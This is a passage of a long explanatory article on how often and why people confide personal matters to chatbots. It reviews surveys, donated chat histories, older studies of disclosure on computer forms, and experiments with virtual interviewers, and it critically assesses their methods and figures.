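# Why People Confide in Conversational AI, and What Their Confidences Do to Developers' Incentives

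## What confiding in a chatbot means and how often people do it

Chatbots are computer programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to reply on almost any subject. People use chatbots to draft emails, fix code and look things up, but also confide in them about debts, symptoms, failing marriages and things they are ashamed of, sometimes before or instead of telling another person. Confiding in a chatbot can bring relief, but it also leaves a record with a company that may earn more if people confide more.

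People were already confiding in computers in the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences back into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In 1968 Slack and Van Cura reported that patients had largely favourable reactions to a computer that took their medical history by asking them questions.

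### Disclosures and confidences

Self-disclosure means telling a listener something about oneself that the listener did not already know. A confidence is a self-disclosure that the speaker expects the listener not to pass on or use against them.

That expectation separates a confidence from other things people type into machines. Someone who searches for "ibuprofen maximum dose" has shown an interest, perhaps a worry, but has not told anyone about themselves. A patient who names the same drug on a hospital's intake form has disclosed a fact the hospital asked for, and knows roughly which staff will read it. A post about painkillers on a public forum can be as intimate as a private conversation, but its author does not expect it to stay secret. If someone writes to a chatbot, "I've been taking eight a day since my husband left, and I haven't told my doctor," and assumes that this will stay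 where it is, it is a confidence. Whether it does stay there depends on how the company stores and reuses chats, which the writer may know nothing about.

People reveal a good deal to chatbots without confiding in them. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) point out in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* that users paste in whole emails and contracts, sensitive details included, to have them summarised or searched. These details are often about other people. Studies that count "personal data" in chats include such disclosures along with actual confidences.

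### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many areas of life a person's disclosures cover, and depth is how intimate they are. Both terms come from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973 to explain how strangers become close. In their account, people begin with safe facts on a few topics and see how the other person responds. If the exchange feels rewarding and has few drawbacks, they cover more topics in more depth; if the other person recoils or gossips, they pull back. Reciprocity, the tendency to answer another's self-disclosure with one's own, keeps the two people's disclosures roughly balanced. Later experiments support part of this account. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people who answered a series of increasingly personal questions grew closer than people who made small talk. The theory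 fits chatbots less well because it describes two parties who each have something to lose. A chatbot has no secrets to share, so a user has less reason to proceed gradually and may begin with something they would tell a friend only after years. Still, in one study cited in the paper, disclosures to chatbots became more personal over repeated sessions.

Kwok and colleagues, who studied how chatbots' replies change as a conversation deepens, divide depth into four levels: public facts, preferences, personal meaning and emotional vulnerability. For example, a hospital pharmacy worker might state a public fact, "I do the night shift at the hospital," and then a preference, that she likes nights better because nobody hovers. She might express personal meaning by saying, "My father had a pharmacy, and I'm no longer sure this was ever my own choice," and emotional vulnerability by saying, "I got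 a dose wrong in March and nobody noticed. I feel sick before every shift."

To classify real messages, the researchers had a language model look for three kinds of disclosure in each one: informational, cognitive and emotional. A message with none of them counts as public, and one with only shallow disclosure counts as preference. One kind at high depth makes a message personal meaning, and two or more make it vulnerability. Ines's last message counts as vulnerability because it contains both a damaging fact and a fear. Plain chatter, such as a remark about getting a coffee, is left off the scale.

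The depth of a disclosure is different from its sensitivity. Ines's bank card number reveals less about her than her taste for night shifts does, but it could do her more harm in the wrong hands.

### How researchers measure disclosure

Comparing how much people disclose to different listeners requires a measure of disclosure, and researchers commonly use four. The easiest is stated willingness, which researchers measure by asking people what they would tell a chatbot or a doctor, and how readily. Thousands of people can answer in a week, but they are predicting their own behavior. Ines may say that she would never mention the dosing error to a machine and then do it at four in the morning. Other studies let people talk first and then have them rate how intimate their own disclosures were. These ratings describe a real conversation, but people apply different standards, and someone who discusses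 fear every week will give a low score to a sentence that Ines found very hard to say.

Researchers can study transcripts instead of relying on self-report. Human coders or a language model can grade each message for depth, and software can count words, first-person pronouns, or terms for feelings. Counting is crude, since a long message about a sofa can score higher than "I was never happy with him." Even careful coders can't tell from a transcript whether the user has already told friends the same story, though that is what makes a confidence interesting. They also can't see what the user typed and then deleted.

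Survey and medical researchers often count admissions of embarrassing behaviour instead. They ask two randomly chosen groups the same questions about drug use, sex or unpaid taxes, one group by machine and the other in person, and compare how often each admits to such behaviour. They usually treat the higher figure as nearer the truth. That is reasonable, since few people invent shameful conduct, but nobody can check it without an outside record. The method also covers only what the questionnaire asks, so it would miss Ines's doubts about her father's profession.

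Using a machine may lead more people to admit to a listed act without leading anyone to say more about what the act meant to them, so a finding on one of these measures can't be assumed to hold for the others.

### How many people confide

The American search company DuckDuckGo surveyed US adults in June 2026. *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that 32% of those who use AI had told a chatbot something they withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts. It was 43% among parents with children at home and 25% among other users. According to PPC Land (2026), the company drew its 1,944 respondents from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and reported the answers unweighted.

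DuckDuckGo gains when people worry about where their secrets go, because it runs Duck.ai, which CyberInsider notes it positions as a more private alternative to conventional chatbot services. This doesn't invalidate its survey, but the wording deserves more attention than the motive. A user who asks a chatbot about a rash and doesn't mention it to a colleague has "withheld" something from a person on the list, which is a weak test of secrecy. Elsewhere in the same post, the company makes the far stronger claim that the parents' answers were things they had never shared with another person. The survey also suggests that the expectation of privacy that defines a confidence may often be mistaken. Some 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% realised that law enforcement can subpoena chats.

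Surveys by organisations that don't sell privacy products give similar figures. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* also found 32%, in September 2025, but the match is partly luck, because the survey asked only about the previous 30 days and, with 353 respondents, had a margin of error of 6.8 points either way. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found in a May 2026 survey that 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and half used it to talk through personal problems or feelings. Those figures cannot sensibly be shares of all adults. Only 27% of adults turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions, and 김 (2026) reports in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, a Korean news story, that YouGov interviewed 4,000 people for the project and then selected 1,000 regular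 AI users.

Respondents told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that they share things with AI that they don't share with other people, including their sexuality and gender, bodily functions, and decisions they were still considering and did not want to bother anyone with. One person sings to it. An autistic respondent uses AI to interpret conversations and plan replies, and seldom tells people about the diagnosis. Only some of these confidences are deep in Altman and Taylor's sense, while others are too trivial or unfinished to take to a friend.

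Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower rates. One in five US adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, a higher share than among older adults, according to the Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a briefing from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites findings that 24% of US adults have used chatbots for mental health and 16% for companionship, and that an estimated 8% of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" in a given week. The figures vary partly because they cover different time periods, and partly because many people who talk through a quarrel with a chatbot would not call it mental health.

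### What people's own chat histories contain

Survey answers depend on what people will admit, and some users underreport their AI use because they think it looks bad. Chat logs avoid this problem, but people may write differently if they know in advance that researchers will read their chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France a few dollars each to request their full histories and donate them. They collected 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, nearly all of which the participants had written with no study in mind.

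The conversations contained 825,000 turns, each consisting of one user message and the reply. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to label whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant that carries out tasks, an advisor with expertise, or a companion on a more equal and social footing. They also used it to mark any personal data, from names and locations to health, family and feelings. When they checked a sample by hand, the labels were right 79% of the time for personal data and 72% for the role.

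Participants disclosed some personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. They did so in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an advisor or assistant. ChatGPT's replies also seemed to matter. Personal data appeared in 26% of turns in which ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, such as by calling itself "I" or saying that it was glad or sorry, and in 20% of turns in which it did not.

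These gaps do not prove that a warm, human-sounding chatbot makes people disclose more. The reply in each turn comes after the message, so a chatbot that answers bad news with "I am so sorry" would produce the 26% pattern even if its manner never prompted anyone to disclose anything. In the companion figure, one sad message could receive both labels, because GPT-4o identified companion turns by their social or empathetic character and counted feelings as personal data. Role-play also makes up 43% of companion conversations, so a user who mentions a dead brother may be speaking as a character. Mental health, the next largest topic there at 24%, is much more likely to contain real confidences.

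The topics also show that people can share personal data without confiding. More than half of the job-search and email-drafting conversations contained personal data, about the same share as for health and mental health. A CV, for example, is full of personal data but is written for strangers to read.

The histories do show that the same people's use changed over time. In May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, companion turns made up 5.7% of the average participant's turns; by mid-2025 they made up 9.1%. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. Spoken conversation may have contributed, since 35% of audio turns were companion turns, compared with 14% of other turns. The participants were heavy users, however. Each needed at least 100 conversations to join, and the average was 461. Three in five were men. People with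 the most to hide may also have declined to share their histories, so Karnam and colleagues are right to present the results as an indication of the direction of change and not as population estimates.

### What share of chatbot use is personal

Companies and universities with access to far more conversations have estimated the share that is personal at between about 2% and 15%. The low figure comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI's researchers, which the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises. The high figure comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times, according to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026). Two counts from 2026 fall between them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on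 about 639,000 conversations from March and April, one per user. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared over the twelve months to June.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations University, on OpenAI's 2025 study | Messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
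| Rutgers University | Emotional support, as a branch of health | about 4% of conversations |
| Anthropic | People asking what they themselves should do in their personal lives | about 6% of conversations |
| Faisal, on OpenAI's internal document | People asking for life advice | about 15% of conversations |
| Karnam and colleagues | Any personal data from the user | 35% of conversations |

Most of the disagreement comes from the middle column, as Rutgers shows with a single set of chats. If each conversation gets one main subject, health accounts for 10.2% of them. The share rises to 22% if a classifier looks for health in every conversation and emotional support counts as health. Emotional support makes up a fifth of that 22%, which gives the 4% in the table.

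Anthropic's strict definition of guidance includes "should I leave him?" but excludes general questions about divorce and people who only want to say how bad their week was. Yet it is loose enough to include questions about careers (26% of guidance conversations) and money (11%), many of which are hardly intimate. Relationship questions make up 12%, or well under 1% of all the conversations Anthropic examined. In OpenAI's internal document, nearly half of the life advice concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, or around 7% of ChatGPT conversations. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's and have more code to write, but the tenfold gap between the two chatbots more likely reflects different rules for what to include.

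Part of the gap between OpenAI's own two figures has a similar cause. One is a share of messages and the other a share of conversations, they come from different years, and "life advice" is a broader category than relationships and reflection. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported that when OpenAI published the 1.9% figure, its researchers called this use "fairly small" and contrasted it with claims that therapy is a core use of chatbots. But at 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages a day.

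OpenAI now updates its numbers regularly. In its *Signals individual data* (2026), the category that seems closest to confiding is "Expressing", which covers messages in which a user expresses views or feelings and seeks no information or action. This would miss many confidences, because most people who confide want something back. If Ines described her mistake and then asked whether she should report it, her message would count as "Asking".

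The classifiers also add noise. When outside researchers worked with the tool that Anthropic's teams use to study conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that its output was sensitive to the wording of the question. Misleading categories are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the underlying chats. A difference of a point or two between studies therefore means little.

This is consistent with the finding that a third of users have confided something, because surveys count people and logs count conversations. Someone who confides in one of their 200 conversations a year counts fully in a survey, but only 0.5% of their conversations in a log are emotional. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also cites earlier research suggesting that emotional conversations are concentrated among more engaged users. Most likely, many people confide occasionally, and a much smaller group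 confides constantly and accounts for a large part of the total.

Personal use in the broadest sense is growing. Work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts fell steadily as a share of the total from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). On Claude, Anthropic found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell by the same seven points while work kept its share, so the change may only reflect students being between assignments. "Personal" here also covers everything outside work and study, including requests for a soup recipe. Reddit posts are closer evidence of confiding. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) records that posts on the site's main ChatGPT forum about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025.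 People who post about a habit are not a representative sample of those who have it, but the rise agrees with what Karnam and colleagues saw in private histories.

All of the conversation counts come from general-purpose chatbots. They exclude companion apps, which are chatbots sold mainly as a friend, partner or character. Talking about oneself is a large part of what these apps are for. The maker of Replika, one such app, reported more than 40 million users in 2025.

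## Fear of judgment and the belief that no person is listening

The usual explanation for why people confide in machines begins with fear of judgment, the worry that a listener will think worse of them for what they say. Suppose Ines considers telling a colleague about the dosing error. She might get advice, or just the relief of having said it, but the colleague might decide she is careless and go on thinking so on every shift they share. If she believes a chatbot will form no opinion of her, telling it seems less risky, and she can still get the relief and some of the advice. This makes some disclosures worthwhile that would be too risky with a colleague.

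If this is right, talking to a machine instead of a person should have little effect on what people say about harmless matters, which they have no reason to hide, and a larger effect on what they say about shameful ones. The effect should be largest for people who worry most about what others think. It should also depend on what speakers believe about the listener, even when they are wrong.

Research on social anxiety fits the second of these predictions. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* cites one study in which socially anxious people disclosed less than others face to face, and another that linked their greater disclosure online to the scarcity of non-verbal cues. Both studies examined conversations between people, so they show only that anxious speakers disclose more when they see fewer signs of a reaction.

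### Presence, observation and anonymity

Someone talking to a machine may feel safer because nobody else is in the room, because they think nobody is following the conversation from elsewhere, or because they think nobody could trace their words back to them. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), use "mere presence" for having another person in the room and "mere belief" for thinking that someone is observing and judging the answers as they come. The third reason, perceived anonymity, is separate from both, although researchers often use "anonymity" loosely for all three.

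If Ines types to a chatbot in the staff room while a colleague eats lunch beside her, a person is present but not reading. If she writes to a crisis line from home without giving her name, a volunteer reads every word but does not know who she is. If she uses a chatbot at home through an account in her own name, she is alone and probably believes that nobody is reading, but she is not anonymous.

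Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet, which then goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is sitting opposite them and they know that somebody will eventually read the sheet. Their reluctance seems to come from having someone learn the answer in front of them.

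People also keep quiet to avoid practical consequences. Ines could lose her job over the error, and a chatbot's lack of opinions doesn't reduce that risk. If an experiment reduces both embarrassment and practical risk, we can't tell from its results which of them had been holding people back.

### What people admit on computer forms

Researchers were comparing what people admitted to a computer, to an interviewer and on paper long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Weisband and Kiesler (1996) pooled the results of 39 such experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, in the meta-analysis *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*. They expressed each result as an effect size, which is the difference in average disclosure between the two groups being compared, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

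The average effect was 0.33 in favour of the computer. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the computer group would disclose more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the computer made no difference. But results varied widely across the experiments, and the average fell to 0.21 when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outlying studies.

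Across studies, computers had a much larger advantage over face-to-face interviews (0.62) than over paper forms (0.20), as one would expect if people mainly hold back from other people. The advantage was also larger for sensitive questions, such as those about drugs, crime or mental health, than for others (0.35 against 0.16), and larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults. Being alone at the computer seemed to help too (0.26 against 0.15), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

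These findings are consistent with the fear-of-judgment explanation but do not test it directly, because nobody had measured the fear. Weisband and Kiesler also considered whether people were careless because the machine was unfamiliar. They mention an "illusion of privacy" and the impression that answers disappear into the computer. Unlike paper forms, some early programs did not let people go back and delete an answer, so a few disclosures may have been accidents.

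Unfamiliarity with computers is a poor explanation for the whole effect. The effect did shrink to some extent as computers spread, as it should have if unfamiliarity was the cause. It averaged 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and was smaller in studies from 1992 to 1994 than in either the earliest group or the one just before. Changes in the questions and in the use of patients did not fully explain the decline. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that newer software, which looked more like a paper form, made people feel more as if they were taking a test. But students, whom the researchers expected to know more about computers, showed no smaller an effect than other adults, and earlier work by Kiesler had found that computer scientists disclosed even more on computers than other people did.

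The effect was still present twenty years later. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled 460 comparisons covering 125,672 people who filled in questionnaires themselves, on paper or on a computer. People reported more undesirable behaviour on the computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when they answered individually rather than in a group. Since nobody asked the questions aloud in either version, removing an interviewer cannot account for the difference. Gnambs and Kaspar think that computers feel more anonymous. Whether an interviewer was nearby made no detectable difference in their analysis, which counts somewhat against any theory that relies on presence alone.

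They also cite evidence for the usual assumption that more admissions mean more honesty. The share of people who say in surveys that they smoke has been as much as 9 percentage points below the share indicated by biological tests. In an earlier review they cite, reports of illegal drug use were typically about 1.3 times as high when people completed the survey themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions.

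Weisband and Kiesler warned that if people are less guarded with computers, then computers are a cheap and easy way to get sensitive information, and marketers and website developers would want to use them for that. This warning is the part of their work most relevant to the companies that now run chatbots.

### Texting a person and texting a machine

Forms differ from interviews in many ways, so it is hard to know which differences make people more candid. A form has no face or voice, and it lets people answer at their own pace. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2015) separated some of these differences by independently varying whether the interview took place by voice or text message and whether a human or an automated system conducted it.

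The researchers randomly assigned iPhone users to one of the four combinations. In the spring of 2012, the 634 who finished all answered the same 32 questions, taken from American social surveys. Ten professional interviewers conducted both the human calls and the human texts, and gave their names to participants. The automated texts opened with a statement that the interview was automated, and the automated calls used a recording of a human interviewer's voice.

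Schober and colleagues counted how many of each person's answers to fifteen of the questions were at the disreputable extreme, such as a number of sexual partners in the top tenth, or never attending religious services. People gave more of these answers by text than by voice (F = 7.87, p < 0.01) and more to automated systems than to humans (F = 7.46, p < 0.01). Each effect size was roughly 0.2. There was no sign that either effect depended on the other, so people who texted an automated system showed both.

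Automation is the closer test of whether people hold back because a person is listening. The same university received all the answers and had everyone's phone number, so respondents were no harder to trace when a machine asked the questions. The main change was that nobody took down their answers as they gave them. The questions on which automation made a reliable difference were how often people drank, went to religious services and read a newspaper. Few people keep their newspaper habits secret, so it is more likely that respondents wanted a human interviewer to think well of them and cared less about impressing a recording.

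Texting also affected answers to other questions. Among people who texted, 46.4% said they had smoked more than 100 cigarettes in their lives, compared with 36.6% of those who spoke, and 25.4% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 12.9%. Embarrassment may explain part of this, since people who texted only had to send one character and didn't have to speak where others might hear. But they also took longer and rounded their numbers less often, so some of them may have remembered more. They were more forthcoming even though their answers stayed on their phones, where somebody else might later find them. Ines might likewise worry less about a lasting record than about a colleague's reaction.

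More people abandoned the automated interviews than the human ones, which could have distorted the comparison if those who quit had less to admit. Schober and colleagues calculated that the 51 people who quit would have had to average 0.05 disreputable answers, against 2.91 among those who finished, to account for the whole difference, which is hardly plausible. However, about 64% of those invited to a human interview started it, compared with 50% of those invited to an automated one. The groups that finished were similar in age, sex, education and income, but may have differed in how private they were. The participants were volunteers, most of whom the researchers had recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the percentages do not describe Americans in general.

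*Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis of studies comparing conversation through computers and in person, found that people disclosed more about themselves face to face overall. A screen therefore does not make people more open in every kind of conversation. Getting to know someone, where a visible, friendly reaction can encourage people to go on, is a different task from answering a stranger's list of awkward questions.

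### A virtual interviewer with a true or false label

Giving a computer a face might bring back the fear of judgment. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment in which people revealed less to a computer "counsellor" with a talking face than to one that used only text. Gratch and colleagues showed everyone the same face and varied what people believed was controlling it.

The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified advertising site Craigslist for a spoken health-screening interview. Each participant was alone in a room with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. She began with easy questions, such as where the participant was from, then asked about symptoms, including poor sleep, and ended with cheerful questions, such as what the participant was most proud of. She nodded, asked people to say more and said she was sorry when they shared bad news.

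The experiment separately varied the label (what researchers told participants they were talking to) and the source (what actually produced the replies). The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was an artificial intelligence that would preserve their anonymity. They told others that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose the replies, but also assured them of anonymity. Under both labels, software controlled some interviews and a hidden operator controlled the rest. The operators chose from a prepared library of questions and reactions, and the researchers had built the software on the same library, so neither source could improvise a better answer.

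Afterwards, participants rated how much they had feared that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings, and how easy the system was to use. They also completed a standard scale that measures impression management, the effort to look good to others, by checking for implausibly flattering claims about oneself. The average scores were as follows.

| Measure | Label: computer | Label: human | Source: software | Source: human |
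|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Usability | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The computer label reduced fear (p = 0.03) and impression management (p = 0.05), but whether software or a person actually ran the interviewer affected neither. Usability was better with the human operators (effect size 0.52), probably because the software made more mistakes. The label's effect on usability, 0.30 in favour of the computer, could have been chance.

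Gratch and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.75 for fear and 0.37 for impression management. The figure for fear appears to be a mistake, because their test statistic implies an effect of about 0.39, as do the group averages and margins of error. The two effects would then be about the same size.

The loss of participants is a bigger problem. Of the 239 recruits, 154 remained after the main exclusions, and software failures removed another nine, leaving 145 for the analysis and 134 for the fear measure. The researchers discarded 21 sessions because the operator had found out which label the participant had heard, which is unlikely to have biased the result much. But they also excluded at least 64 people, more than a quarter of the recruits, for answering incorrectly when asked after the interview who had been in control.

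Leaving those people out makes sense if the aim is to study belief, since a label can't work on someone who doesn't accept it. But it also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. A nervous woman might be told that the interviewer is a computer, feel judged anyway, and conclude that there must be a person behind it. Excluding her removes a frightened participant from the computer group and makes the label look more calming than it was. Comparing everyone by label, whatever they believed, would avoid this problem. With p-values so close to the conventional 0.05 threshold, a modest bias of this sort could matter.

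The human label also implied both that a person was choosing the replies and that a person was watching. Participants' remarks suggest that the watching bothered them more. One said they "would have felt more comfortable if nobody was watching", and another would have said "a lot more stuff" without people listening in the next room. By contrast, a participant who believed the interviewer was automated explained sharing many personal things by saying that a human being would be judgmental.

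Apart from those remarks, the conference paper says little about what people actually disclosed, because its measures cover fear and self-presentation. A journal article from the same year, *It's only a computer: Virtual humans increase willingness to disclose*, adds measures of behaviour, including an observer's ratings of answers to sensitive questions. It has the same four authors and, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*, the same number of recruits, 239, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment and should not count as a second confirmation. People disclosed more openly when they thought they were speaking only to the computer, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

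Neither paper compares the virtual interviewer with a face-to-face human interviewer. Faust and Artstein made that comparison in *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* and found that people talked substantially less to the animated character, which a human controlled. This doesn't rule out that people are less afraid of a virtual interviewer, because they may also have less to say to it.

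### Soldiers who reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer

In a later experiment, the same group tested whether American soldiers returning from deployment would report more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to a virtual interviewer than on their official health assessment (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*). The assessment goes into soldiers' military records, and admitting to symptoms can affect future postings and security clearances. Many soldiers also feel stigma about the condition.

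Researchers studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had spent a year in Afghanistan, and had usable data from 24. Each soldier answered three questions about PTSD symptoms on the official form, on an anonymised computer version and in a private conversation with a virtual interviewer. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised form and 0.79 to the interviewer. These averages amount to about 6, 8 and 19 symptoms in total, so a few soldiers who reported more to the interviewer could have produced much of the difference.

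The small gap between the two forms is surprising. If soldiers were mainly afraid for their careers, they should have reported many more symptoms when the form was kept out of their records. In an earlier study, soldiers had reported two to four times as many symptoms anonymously. Lucas and colleagues had only 24 participants and may have missed the effect. They concluded that the interviewer's friendly manner had added something that anonymity could not.

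That is possible, but the questions also differed. On the forms, people answered yes or no to questions about experiences in the past month. The interviewer asked, "Can you tell me about any times recently when you felt jumpy", which almost implies that there were some. The researchers therefore ran a larger study with the same wording in both versions. The 126 serving soldiers and veterans reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymised form, a difference that was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

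The gap was clear only among people who had scored below the median on a separate PTSD questionnaire. They reported 0.53 symptoms in the interview and 0.17 on the form, while those above the median reported almost the same number in both. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer could detect people who hide their symptoms on paper. But someone with mild symptoms might also tick "no" on a form, then mention a bad night when invited to talk, which a coder marks as "yes". Everyone also completed the anonymised form first, so they had time to think about the questions before the interview.

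The experiment was a limited test of fear of judgment because no soldier spoke to a human interviewer. Both the interview and the anonymised form involved a machine, privacy and a promise of confidentiality. If soldiers did report more symptoms to the virtual interviewer, the cause was probably something in the conversation itself rather than the absence of a person.

### Users who value a listener that is not human

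None of these experiments involved a modern chatbot, which can follow a long story and reply to its details. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) examines people who use such systems, with data from a 2025 online survey of 2,400 generative AI users in Japan. The advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings had carried out the survey for other purposes.

Shibuya proposes that people confide most in an AI when it seems to have no opinion of them but to think the way they do. He measured the first condition by whether respondents selected a statement that they don't have to worry about what the partner thinks because it is not human. He measured the second by their agreement that the AI's logic or thought process resembled their own. The outcome was whether they had consulted AI about matters they could not tell others.

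| Perception of the AI | People | Had consulted it about such matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| Thinks like me | 262 | 16.8% |
| Not human, so no worry | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both | 61 | 52.5% |

The share of people who had confided was about six times as high in the group with both perceptions as in the group with neither, though only 61 people had both. Shibuya describes this as an eleven-fold increase in the likelihood of disclosure, but the figure he reports, 11.35, is a ratio of odds, not of likelihoods. He also writes of a synergy between the two perceptions, but their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects. Not having to worry about the listener's opinion made far more difference than feeling that the listener thought in a similar way.

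These figures cannot show that seeing AI as non-human causes people to confide in it, because the survey took place at one point in time and the confiding could easily have come first. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months and never felt embarrassed has good reason to conclude that it doesn't judge, and may come to feel that it thinks as they do. People with a secret and nobody to tell may also be more likely both to confide and to appreciate a listener without opinions. And the statement about non-humanity mentions not having to worry about what the partner thinks, which is the very explanation being tested. Shibuya has shown that people who give this reason for using AI are also likely to have told it something private, which is less than his theory requires.

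Most of those who had confided in AI did not give this reason. Of the 289 survey respondents who had consulted AI about things they could not tell others, 69 selected the statement about not having to worry, and 176 reported neither perception. Some may have overlooked the statement in a long questionnaire, but others probably had different reasons, such as wanting an answer when nobody they knew was awake.

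## Trust, and the studies in which chatbots hear no more than people do

Even someone who does not fear being judged has to trust a listener to keep a secret, understand it and respond sensibly before confiding. A chatbot might give Ines bad advice about whether to report the dosing error, or the company behind it might leak the conversation. If people fear a machine's judgment less but also trust it less, they may tell it no more than they would tell a person.

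In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they would expect if they told a chatbot or another person about a recent emotional experience. On average, they expected the person to be more judgmental (effect size 0.71) but also more supportive (0.43). They expected the chatbot to be slightly more confidential (0.17) and about as good at giving advice.

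These averages combine two groups with very different views. The two-thirds who preferred to tell the chatbot thought it would keep a secret better than a person. The third who preferred a person thought the opposite, and did not expect the person to be any more judgmental than the chatbot. When the researchers considered all four beliefs together, expected emotional support best predicted whom people would choose, followed closely by freedom from judgment. Confidentiality and advice were weaker predictors.

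Health information seems to make people more cautious. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and rate how likely they were to share details such as their medical data with a chatbot. The average rating was 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint. People who worried more about risks, including leaks of private information, were less willing to share, but the benefits people saw in chatbots predicted willingness about three times as strongly as these worries did. The sensitivity of the condition made no detectable difference to willingness. The researchers did not ask what people would tell a doctor, so the study can't show whether they would prefer to confide in a doctor or a chatbot.

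### Less fear, less trust and equal intimacy

*Digital Confessions* (Croes and colleagues, 2024) measured fear of judgment and trust in the same experiment, with 286 participants. It compared a human listener with a chatbot, each in a low-empathy and a high-empathy version. Participants feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate in both cases.

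Perceived anonymity was the only factor that directly predicted intimacy, so there is little sign that fear or trust had much influence on what people disclosed, or that the lower fear and the lower trust cancelled out. The researchers explain the result with a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to each other. This accounts for the equal intimacy, but not for why people feared and trusted one listener more than the other. The finding about anonymity is also only a correlation, and people who had just revealed something intimate may have reassured themselves that nobody could trace it.

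The result also doesn't rule out a small advantage for chatbots. An experiment with about 143 people per listener has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.33, but would often miss one of 0.2, which is roughly what Schober and colleagues found when they automated their interviews. People may also judge intimacy by what is normal for the listener. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce might consider that very intimate for a chat with a machine, while someone who tells a person the same story might not.

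### A medical consultation that participants imagined

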